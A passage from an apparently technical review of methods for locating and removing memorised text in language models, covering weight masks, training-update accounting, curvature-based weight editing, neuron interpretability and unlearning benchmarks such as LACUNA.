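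BalancedSubnet also removed roughly 2–10% of the weights in the Pythia models, while most other weight-based methods removed less than 0.01%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, that is between about 140 and 690 million weights for BalancedSubnet. Sakarvadia's team take the difference to mean that the other methods fail to find the right weights, but it could also mean that BalancedSubnet does something other than remove stored text.

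The mask could lower recall by slightly redirecting the computation in thousands of places, as fine-tuning might, even if few of the deleted weights held any of the text. The method adapts a technique for finding working subnetworks inside networks with random, untrained weights. If choosing which weights to keep can produce an ability in an untrained network, then a mask over billions of trained weights can create new behaviour as well as erase old behaviour.

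BalancedSubnet also learns a single mask for the whole set of passages, so it does not link any weight to a particular passage. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that it works less well than curvature-based editing on memorised text that it was not given. This makes it less useful for removing memorised text from a model, but it is mildly encouraging for localisation, because a mask that merely damaged the model's general recall mechanism should have affected unseen passages just as much.

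### Adding up influence over training

The third score comes from the update accounting for Pythia. For each weight, Eichin and colleagues added up its contributions to the change in loss over all 64 of their memorised sequences and every checkpoint up to a chosen step. If a weight contributed −0.03 and +0.01 to the loss on two sequences at one checkpoint, and −0.02 and 0 at the next, its score would be −0.04. Weights with the most negative scores rank first, because they did the most to lower the loss on the memorised text.

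The researchers set the top-ranked weights to zero in the finished model and counted how many of the 64 sequences it could still complete. They excluded the normalisation parameters and, in the main test, the embeddings. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights. They also tried replacing the selected weights with the average of their group, which worked about as well as zeroing.

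Removing a very small fraction of Pythia-1B's eligible weights was enough to bring recall close to zero. The fraction was 0.0002 with scores accumulated up to step 2,000, and 0.00002 with scores from later in training. Biderman and colleagues give the model's size as 805,736,448 parameters outside the embeddings, so the two fractions come to about 161,000 and 16,000 weights. The smaller number is about 250 weights per sequence, or eight per token of continuation.

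The loss on control sequences rose by less than 0.1 in the smaller ablations, so the model typically gave each correct token up to 10% less probability. Only the largest ablations broke the model. The results were similar in the other models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each size, some number of deletions stopped recall and left the control loss largely unchanged.

Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat, because deleting 16,000 arbitrary weights out of 806 million would probably have little effect on any behaviour. Beating it shows only that recall is not so fragile that any deletion of that size would stop it. A harder test would rank the weights by their influence on the control sequences and delete the top 16,000. If this also stopped recall, the score would be finding weights that matter for text in general.

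### Why embedding weights rank high

Eichin's team first ranked all the weights together, and the input embeddings dominated the list. Deleting them stopped recall, but the loss on control sequences rose as recall fell. The team concluded that the embeddings' high scores were an artefact of training and left the embeddings out.

AdamW probably explains much of this. The input embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a row has a gradient only when its token appears in the batch. AdamW's running average of squared gradients is therefore small for an uncommon token, so the row moves a long way when the token does appear. A large update in a helpful direction gives a large influence score, and the input embeddings did have the largest updates of any part of the model.

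The simulation may have exaggerated the effect. In real training, the running average includes the current gradient, which limits the size of the step. Eichin and colleagues instead estimated the average from 256 separate sequences. If a token never appears in those sequences, their formula puts its average at zero, so the update is divided by only a tiny constant. The simulated update for that token's row could then be far larger than any in training.

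Deleting embedding weights harms the model's performance on ordinary text as well as memorised text, because every text that contains a token uses that token's row. If the row for "church" loses its largest entries, the model receives a distorted input whenever the word appears, whether in a memorised prayer or an ordinary news report. No later layer has an undamaged copy of the row.

Leaving out the embeddings was reasonable, and Stoehr's team did so too. But the researchers could spot this artefact only because the damage to control text was so large. An internal weight can also score highly because the model uses it for many texts, and deleting it might do too little damage to show up in an average.

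### Storage or a shared route to it

The ablation by Eichin and colleagues is causal evidence that recall of these sequences depends on the selected weights. They see it as causal evidence for a stronger claim, that the accounting finds where the memories are.

Storage does not easily explain the early scores. By step 2,000, the model had processed only about 2% of its training data, so it had probably not yet seen most of the recollected sequences. The scores exist only because the researchers inserted the sequences into simulated updates. The weights that rank highly at this point therefore cannot owe their rank to already storing the passages. They could be places where the model would later store them, but it seems more likely that they belong to machinery that forms early and that the model uses for many passages.

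The position of the weights suggests the same thing. Most of them are in attention layers, even though the MLPs contribute most to the self-alignment of memorised sequences. Both can be true if the MLPs' contribution is spread thinly over many more weights. Zeroing a single first-layer head had already stopped most recall in Pythia-1B. Such a head has about 2.1 million weights, going by the dimensions that Biderman and colleagues publish, so 16,000 weights is less than 1% of one head. Damaging the most important weights in a few heads might therefore be enough to block access to passages that remain stored in the MLPs.

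Eichin's team also selected and tested the weights on the same 64 sequences. They could instead rank the weights using half of the sequences and test recall on the other half. If the model could still complete the unused half, the weights would be specific to the passages used to select them; otherwise, they would belong to a shared mechanism. A much larger test is feasible, since *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a study of attention-head pruning, draws 20,000 memorised sequences for each Pythia model from the same public list.

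The number of weights involved also varies enormously between methods:

| Study | Model | Weights changed | Change made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | About 85,000 | Fine-tuned |
| Sakarvadia and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Roughly 140 to 690 million | Set to zero |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia-1B | About 16,000 to 161,000 | Set to zero |

The counts are not directly comparable because the models and passages differ. Still, model size and the number of passages alone do not easily explain a gap of at least several hundredfold between the two studies that deleted weights. Very different selections of weights can stop recall, so stopping it does not identify one set of weights as the place where a passage is stored. Running all three rankings on the same model and passages would show how far their selections overlap.

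Researchers have studied the side effects of ablation less than its effect on recall. The main checks in the Pythia-1B ablation were the average loss on 64 short control sequences and the share of generated control tokens that changed. An average can hide serious damage to a narrow ability, such as copying a name from earlier in the text, which early attention heads might support. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that the effects on robustness and other predictions are unclear. They had already run the BLiMP grammar benchmark on every checkpoint, so running it on the ablated models, together with a test of copying, would be an easy first step.

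## Are directions in weight matrices a better unit than neurons or weights?

The searches over single weights selected between 16,000 and several hundred million weights, and very different selections all stopped recall. One possible reason is that a memory is a pattern that runs through a whole matrix and changes most of its weights a little. If so, no list of weights or neurons would isolate it cleanly.

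### How two memories can share every cell

In a simple associative memory, a matrix links an input vector k to an output vector v by adding the pattern vkᵀ. Suppose a matrix has to store two links:

- the input (0.6, 0.8) should give (1, 2)
- the input (0.8, −0.6) should give (3, 1)

Adding the two patterns gives a matrix with rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), which produces both outputs exactly. Every cell holds part of both links. Setting the top-left cell to zero damages both links, changing the outputs to (−0.8, 2) and (0.6, 1). Zeroing the first column, as a neuron ablation would, also damages both. But subtracting the first link's pattern removes that link completely and leaves the other intact.

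Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, argue that a transformer's MLP is naturally a memory of this general kind. They calculated an MLP's weights directly from a list of facts, without training, and a transformer block could then use the MLP to recall those facts. So an MLP can hold facts in this way, though a trained model might arrange them differently.

The small example was easy because we knew which patterns went into the matrix. Given only the finished matrix, we could split it into patterns in infinitely many ways. The standard split, into singular vectors, requires all the outputs to be at right angles. The outputs in our example, (1, 2) and (3, 1), are not at right angles, so this split would mix the two links. A better rule might depend on how the model uses the matrix.

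### Ranking directions by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, chooses directions by their curvature. At a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance d along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cd². A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.06 if the curvature is 12 and by 0.005 if it is 1.

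A complete account of curvature needs one number for every pair of weights. For a matrix with 16 million cells, that is 256 trillion numbers. Merullo's team therefore use K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), an approximation that other researchers developed to speed up training. For each MLP matrix W, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a sample of its training text, here about 20 million tokens. At each token, record the activation vector a that enters W and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it.
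2. Average the products aaᵀ over all tokens to get a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both. Those of A are input directions v at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue μ is the average squared activation along its direction. Those of G are output directions u, with eigenvalues λ that measure the gradient in the same way.
4. Pair every u with every v. Each pair defines a weight direction uvᵀ, with an estimated curvature of λ × μ.
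5. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and remove the rest from W.

The eigenvalues multiply because one token's gradient for the whole matrix is gaᵀ, and its strength along uvᵀ is (u · g) × (v · a). The curvature is the average square of that strength. K-FAC approximates it as the average of (u · g)² times the average of (v · a)², which is accurate if large activations and large gradients occur independently.

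Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix, G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the threshold is 75%. The last two columns show made-up values for how much of each direction is in W.

| Direction | Curvature | Running share of total | Amount in W | Amount after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 4 × 3 = 12 | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 95% | 4 | 0 |
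| u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100% | 3 | 0 |

The first direction falls short of 75% and the second takes the total past it, so the edit keeps those two. The rule ignores the amounts in W. By the formula ½cd², removing u₂v₁ᵀ does ½ × 3 × 4² = 24 units of damage, while removing u₁v₂ᵀ would have done only 8. The edit is designed to test whether memorised text depends on the flat directions, not to minimise damage.

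### Why a sharp memory looks flat on average

This idea seems to contradict earlier research, which found that the loss on a single memorised example is unusually sharp. A small change to the relevant weights can destroy an exact answer the model has stored, whereas an answer that follows from a general rule tends to survive.

The two findings are compatible because the sharp directions differ from one example to the next. In a hypothetical model with 1,000 memorised passages, each passage has a curvature of 100 along a private direction, 0 along the other passages' private directions, and 5 along a direction that all the passages share. For any one passage, the private direction is 20 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all the passages, each private direction has a curvature of only 0.1, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 5, making it 50 times as sharp as each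 private one.

Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions largely cancel, which is less accurate because this kind of curvature is an average of squares and can't be negative.

Memorised text may also look flat because of how the gradients are computed. The team draw each target token from the model's own predictions instead of using the real next token. If the model gives a token a probability of 99.9%, that token is almost always the one drawn, and the gradient is close to zero. Passages that the model recites with high probability therefore add little to the average, and might look flat even if they shared their directions. Some of the earlier studies measured sharpness by varying the input rather than the weights, so they don't show which explanation matters more.

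On either explanation, a direction with low average curvature has little effect on the loss for most text. It could hold a memorised passage, support a rare skill, or do nothing useful.

### Activation differences in OLMo 2

Before editing anything, Merullo's team checked whether the model uses the flat directions more for memorised text than for other text. They took passages that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could recite and measured how strongly the activations entering each MLP pointed along each group of input directions.

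In the layer 22 MLP, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did. The difference shifted steadily across the groups in between. Singular vectors also separated the two kinds of text in a few places, such as the last layer, but without this steady shift.

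These are differences of degree, since both kinds of text use both ends of the range. The separation also depends on weight decay during training. In image models trained with different amounts of weight decay, the separation generally grew as weight decay increased, with a jump at about 0.3. It might therefore be weaker in a model trained with little weight decay.

### Removing the flat directions from a language model

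An MLP in OLMo 2 has two input matrices, called gate and up, and multiplies their outputs to get each neuron's activation. After trying various layers and thresholds, Merullo's team edited both matrices in layers 23 to 25 of 32, keeping 60% of the curvature.

They compared this with BalancedSubnet, the learned mask over single weights, and with an edit that removed the weakest singular vectors. The memorised text came in two sets. The first consisted of 1,000 passages from the training data, each with a 64-token opening and a 48-token continuation. They used half of these to train BalancedSubnet and choose the settings for the curvature edit, and the other half for testing. The second set consisted of famous historical quotations, in which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. No method had used the quotations before the test.

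| Model and edit | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, none | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, singular vectors | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, none | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
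| 1B, singular vectors | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

After any of the three edits, the models recited almost none of the training passages. The quotations are more informative because they show whether an edit works on memorised text that wasn't used to design it. The curvature edit did far better on the quotations than BalancedSubnet in both models. It also left the larger model with lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet did, but not the smaller one.

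The comparison with singular vectors is much closer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing weak singular vectors worked almost as well on the quotations as the curvature edit and left perplexity slightly lower, without using any data to find the directions. The curvature edit had a clearer lead in the smaller model, and when the team also counted quotations that were at least three-quarters correct (23.8% against 30.4%). So there is good evidence that removing some kinds of weight direction suppresses memorised text broadly, but only moderate evidence that curvature is the best way to choose the directions.

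The best singular-vector edit was in layer 21, which the curvature edit did not change, yet the two edits suppressed almost the same amount of recall. It is more likely that recall passes through both layers than that each holds the only copy of the passages.

The edits also had different side effects. Given the opening of a memorised passage, the 7-billion-parameter model often repeated the word "measure" after the BalancedSubnet edit, but usually wrote sensible prose after the curvature edit. For example, given the first words of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the curvature-edited model still placed the Dursleys in Privet Drive but moved the street to London. But on ordinary text, BalancedSubnet changed the ranking of the most likely next tokens less than the curvature edit did.

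The model could still reproduce some of the suppressed text. When Merullo's team changed the positions of the prompts, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit, and also roughly doubled for the other two methods. The team does not claim to have removed the memories, and expects that further training could restore some of them.

The ranking needs no examples of memorised text, but the team used them to choose the layers and the threshold. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges this and suggests that statistics of the dataset might eventually be enough. It also describes memorised examples as sharing a region of the curvature spectrum, which is a range of curvature values rather than a location in the model. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million pairs of directions, and two passages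 can both rely on flat ones without sharing any. The method removes the flat directions together, so it doesn't show which ones a particular passage relies on.

### Wrong labels in image models

The results were cleaner for image models. Merullo's team trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10% of the pictures random labels. They edited the MLPs in its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

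| Edit | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given instead | Accuracy on new pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular vectors | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The edited model correctly classified two-thirds of the pictures that had been mislabelled in its training data. This fits the addition experiment by Du and colleagues, in which a small transformer computed the correct sum before replacing it with a memorised one. The curvature edit also improved accuracy on new pictures, though not to the 77.2% that the same design reached when trained without wrong labels.

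Here the curvature edit did better than singular vectors for the same reduction in memorisation. But wrong labels are the ideal case for the curvature edit, because the network already has a general rule that gives the right answer once the edit removes the memorised exception.

### Losses in arithmetic and factual recall

If flat directions held only memorised text, removing them would not affect a language model's other abilities. Merullo's team tested this on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with a range of benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on some of them.

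| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA, with the source page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

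The curvature edit preserved logical reasoning and sometimes improved it. It also mostly preserved the model's ability to answer questions about a supplied text, but the model did worse on the same kind of question when it had to answer from memory. Performance fell most on arithmetic. In one problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 220 instead of 260.

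The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on questions about a country's largest city changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on questions about a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model. This loss is partly expected if the edit works, because a fact learned from a handful of documents is close to a memorised example, but a developer would still want to keep many of these facts.

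Arithmetic is harder to interpret. The model may have memorised many small sums, so that removing memorised content also removes the answers. Or it may have a real method for adding that relies on precise directions little other text uses. Merullo and colleagues accept that their results fit both explanations. A useful test would compare the edit's effect on sums that appear in OLMo's training data with its effect on equally difficult sums that don't. If the edit broke both kinds of sum equally, memorised answers could not be the whole explanation.

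The losses suggest that curvature separates widely used directions from narrowly used ones, and that memorised text is only one of the things that depend on the narrowly used directions. BalancedSubnet suppressed the training passages almost as well as the curvature-based method and did much less harm to factual recall and arithmetic, but the model could still recite most of the quotations. Neither method suppressed memorised text in general while preserving the abilities that use similar directions.

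### Directions within and across attention heads

The curvature edit covered only MLPs, although several ablations on Pythia suggested that attention is involved in memorisation. Other researchers have developed ways to split attention into directions.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the matrices of each head, and those of each MLP, into singular vectors. They give every resulting direction a multiplier between 0 and 1 and train the multipliers to minimise

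(change in the model's predictions) + λ × (sum of all multipliers)

As in Slimming, the second term turns down whatever the task doesn't need. For most of the matrices, the method turns a direction down by mixing in that direction's activation from a slightly altered prompt. This keeps the inputs to later layers close to normal, which avoids some of the disruption caused by setting activations to zero.

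One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified heads that copy the right name. Ahmad and colleagues found that only a few directions within those heads matter for the task, and that a single head can combine several functions along different directions. The other two tasks are choosing "he" or "she" and completing a range of years with a later year. None of the three requires recalling a training passage, so they do not show whether the method can isolate a memorised passage.

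Splitting each head separately may not capture a whole mechanism, because a mechanism may extend over several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a method that allows mechanisms to span heads. Like the singular-vector method, it writes each matrix as a sum of simple patterns, but the patterns need not be at right angles and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. In principle, this could recover the two links in the small matrix above, which singular vectors would mix.

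Training chooses the patterns so that they add up to the original matrix and as few as possible matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the patterns that don't matter for that input must leave the output nearly unchanged, so the method searches for the most damaging combination and trains against it. This test is stricter than most ablation studies, which usually try only one or a few combinations.

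Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In the attention layers, the patterns typically spanned several heads. One pair of patterns detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Their detailed case studies cover pronouns and closing brackets, and they edited by hand how the model predicts emotions. These are general behaviours, so the method's value for memorised passages is an open question. A passage that occurs once may also be too rare for the method to learn a pattern for it, and could end up in the unexplained remainder.

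Eichin and colleagues could stop most recall by removing a single head, but only in the smaller Pythia models. Patterns that span heads might still explain this difference. Larger models may have several copies of the mechanism, as Eichin and colleagues suggested, or one mechanism spread over several heads. Removing a pattern that spans those heads would help distinguish these explanations.

The curvature edit and BalancedSubnet differ in their unit, what they optimise and the data they use, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. For a fairer comparison, a researcher could train Ahmad's multipliers with BalancedSubnet's objective, then do the same with multipliers for neurons and for single weights. If directions did better on the same passages, the unit would be the likely reason.

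### Are neurons clear enough after all?

Much of the interest in directions comes from the belief that single neurons are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes this view and describes each neuron as contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context.

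In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Cammarata argued that this picture is mostly wrong. The essay calls each sign of a neuron's activation a "pole", so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. According to the essay, many neurons that seem to mix jobs grew from a single starting point. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

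Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. The claim is weaker for GPT-2 XL, an older model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 of its neurons, compared with the 1.7% that a 2023 project could interpret, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Better tools and a different standard could both have contributed to that rise. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

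Independent work supports treating neurons as a reasonable unit. Researchers often replace neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give equally sparse descriptions.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured how many activations a model needs at once. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its specialised MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. This result may not hold as well in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller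 share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Average loss is a poor measure of how much memorised text a model has forgotten. The curvature edit stopped the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from reciting nearly all of the training passages, yet raised its loss on ordinary text by only about 6%, judging by its perplexity. A 2.9% rise could therefore accompany the removal of much memorised text. Flat directions look unimportant because few texts depend on them, and the same may be true of weak activations.

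*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, gives more direct evidence about stored information. It looks at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters adds "John" for two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote a certain Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

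Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So neurons can be easy to interpret even when no single neuron or small group stores the fact.

The same may be true of a memorised passage. The neuron that adds "John" would help the model recite both a verse from the Gospel and a manual for the password cracker, so deleting it would harm both. The combination of neurons active at each word would be specific to the verse, but that combination depends on attention and on the neurons' incoming weights. Neurons could then be a good unit for describing how a model recites a passage but a poor one for deleting it. Researchers could test this by repeating Shone and Dunlap's analysis on passages the model recites word for word and counting how many of the neurons involved also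 matter for control text.

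## How can a claim about where a memory is stored be checked?

A search for where a model stores a memorised passage always returns a list of heads, neurons, weights or directions. In a normally trained model, there is no known correct answer to check that list against, because every example can change every weight and nobody knows which of those changes store a given passage.

One workaround is to treat the location found by a localisation method as the correct answer. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) does this to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces particular information. In two open models, the researchers located "concept vectors", weight vectors that each encode one concrete concept, and checked whether unlearning methods altered them. Existing methods hardly changed the vectors and mostly stopped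 the models from using them. Ablating the vectors themselves removed the associated knowledge.

The ablation shows that the models depended on these vectors, but the knowledge might also depend on weights that the search missed. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue that judging one localisation method by another is circular, because the score measures only how far the two agree. Two methods could agree because they share a flaw. For example, two gradient-based rankings might both favour weights that AdamW moves a long way, whether or not those weights store anything.

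Researchers can check a claim about where a memory is stored by choosing the location before the model learns the text. The INJ test did this by training only chosen neurons on single sentences. LACUNA chooses individual weights instead, and its much longer training run also includes ordinary text.

### Personal records planted in chosen weights

Boglioni's team split 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups. The profiles include details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. For each group, the team randomly selected 5% of the eligible weights, called a mask, with no overlap between masks. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalisation parameters and the last two layers.

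They then continued pretraining two models, an OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and an OLMo 3 with 7 billion. The training data contained about 3.4 billion tokens of records and questions about them, mixed with 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. When a model trained on a record from group 2, the software set the gradient to zero everywhere outside group 2's mask. Ordinary text could change all the weights. Finally, the team used 150 of the profiles to teach the last two layers to answer questions like "What is her email address?". From the other profiles, they kept only those the model could answer questions about.

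Accuracy on general benchmarks stayed close to that of the original models, but the masks made memorising harder. Masks of 1% or 2% of the weights did not work in either model, although 1% of the smaller model is still on the order of ten million weights for the records of about 200 people. Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia-1B from recalling 64 passages by deleting about 16,000 weights. The records and passages differ, and masked training may use its weights inefficiently. Even so, the number of weights needed to break recall may be a poor guide to the number needed to store the text.

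To test unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues chose three groups for the model to forget and three for it to keep. The forget masks together cover 15% of the eligible weights. A precise unlearning method should change these weights and leave the others unchanged.

They measured precision with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget masks scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside them. In the simplest version, the score is the size of the weight's change. Suppose unlearning changes two weights inside the masks by 5 and 3 units, and two outside by 4 and 1. The inside weight changed more in three of the four possible inside-outside pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. It would be about 0.5 if the changes were unrelated to the masks, and 1 if every weight inside them changed more than every weight outside. The team also tried other scores, such as how far unlearning reversed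 the change from learning the records, and reported the highest AUC for each method.

The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. The middle columns give the share of answer tokens that the model still ranked first after unlearning.

| Method | Weights it can change | Correct tokens, records to forget | Correct tokens, records to keep | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
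| AlphaEdit | MLP matrices in five early layers | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | Modules selected by gradients | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | No restriction | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | Only those in the forget masks | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO, the best of the standard methods, removed most of the email addresses, but it picked out the right weights hardly better than chance. OracleGrad uses a simple objective that raises the loss on the records to forget and lowers it on the records to keep. Its AUC is high by design, because it can change only the weights inside the masks. But it also forgot more and kept more of the model's general ability. Removing email addresses from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by 28.8 points with SimNPO and 1.5 points with OracleGrad.

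Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the deleted records, and the less precise edits generally left more of them recoverable. This suggests that some methods hide a record without erasing it. Exceptions include SimNPO, which resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex, which left no phone numbers recoverable in the larger model (AUC 0.500).

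### Would natural storage look like a random mask?

LACUNA's answer key is reliable because the masks are arbitrary, but this also makes the test unlike ordinary training. A random mask covers about the same share of every eligible layer, head and neuron, so a method cannot beat chance by selecting whole layers or modules. Boglioni's team found that AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise within the parts they edited.

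It is also hard to locate a random mask from gradients. If a matrix W turns an input x into Wx, the gradient for the cell in row i and column j is gᵢxⱼ, where gᵢ is the gradient for output i. This formula is the same whether or not the cell was in the mask when the model learned the record. A method that follows the gradient will therefore change cells inside and outside the mask by similar amounts, which is close to what SimNPO did.

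In ordinary training, by contrast, the optimiser rescales a passage's gradients and uses them to update the weights, so weights with large gradients for a passage are more likely to store it. The masks break this connection, so a method that scores 0.5 on LACUNA might do better on natural memories. The low scores show that the standard methods missed the planted weights, but they don't show that localisation fails in general.

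A fairer test might use masks made of whole attention heads and neurons. Boglioni and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs and found no clear difference in how much the models memorised. They chose scattered weights because doing so requires no assumptions about the architecture. They also accept that storage in ordinary models may not be very localised.

OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its objective and the weights it can change, so its advantage is hard to attribute to the location. The missing comparison would apply OracleGrad's objective to a random 15% of the weights. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the objective or from changing fewer weights, not from knowing where the records were.

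### Unlearning from the wrong neurons

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran a comparison of this kind on MLP neurons. They trained a model on nine-tenths of a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, holding back the other tenth as the facts to forget. They then picked 10% of the neurons at random and taught the model the held-back facts by changing only those neurons' outgoing vectors. To make the model forget these facts, they tried changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set that had not been used to learn them.

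The table shows how well four standard unlearning methods balanced forgetting against keeping the other facts. Higher is better, and each figure is an average over five random seeds.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, correct neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, other neurons | OLMo 2 7B, correct neurons | OLMo 2 7B, other neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
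| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

In half of these comparisons the wrong neurons did slightly better, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A second measure, forgetting at the point where each model had lost 5% of its general ability, gave the same result. A test with five seeds could miss a small advantage but should have detected a large one.

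Editing neurons that don't store a fact can still stop a model from recalling it, because the edit can cancel the memory's effect without removing the memory. Suppose the model recalls a fact because neuron 1 has activation 2 and outgoing vector (2, 0), which adds (4, 0) to the output. Setting that vector to zero removes the contribution. But if neuron 2 is also active on the question, with activation 1, adding (−4, 0) to its outgoing vector has the same effect on the answer. After this second edit, the fact is still in neuron 1, and anything that later disturbs neuron 2 could bring it back.

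Lee's team considered whether unlearning methods fail to benefit from knowing where facts are stored because they adjust only the final output. They therefore trained the model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the version that had never learned the facts. Neurons that did not store the facts could be trained to reproduce those outputs about as well as the neurons that did.

This doesn't directly contradict LACUNA, because Lee measures what a model produces after unlearning, while part of the case for OracleGrad is that less information could be recovered afterwards. In the example above, the two edits look identical until something changes neuron 2. Running LACUNA's recovery test on Lee's models would show whether editing the right neurons makes information harder to recover, even when the outputs look no different.

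Lee and colleagues also tested existing localisation methods on the same facts in models trained normally. They scored neurons by activation size and by versions of two methods designed for unlearning, then unlearned the facts using the top-scoring 10%. In both models, randomly chosen neurons gave a better balance than those selected by any of the three methods. Successful unlearning on located neurons is therefore very weak evidence about where a fact is stored, unless random neurons do worse.

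### Changing a fact in a layer that does not seem to hold it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar result for fact editing. It studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, it compared how much of the information a layer seemed to carry with how easily editing that layer could replace the fact.

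For the first measurement they used causal tracing, which starts by adding noise to the tokens that name the subject. In one example, the prompt says that the Space Needle is in the city of, and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. With noise, this falls to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original MLP outputs from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and see how much of the probability returns:

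tracing effect = (probability after copying − noisy probability) ÷ (original probability − noisy probability)

If copying raised the probability to 0.46, the effect would be about 0.5.

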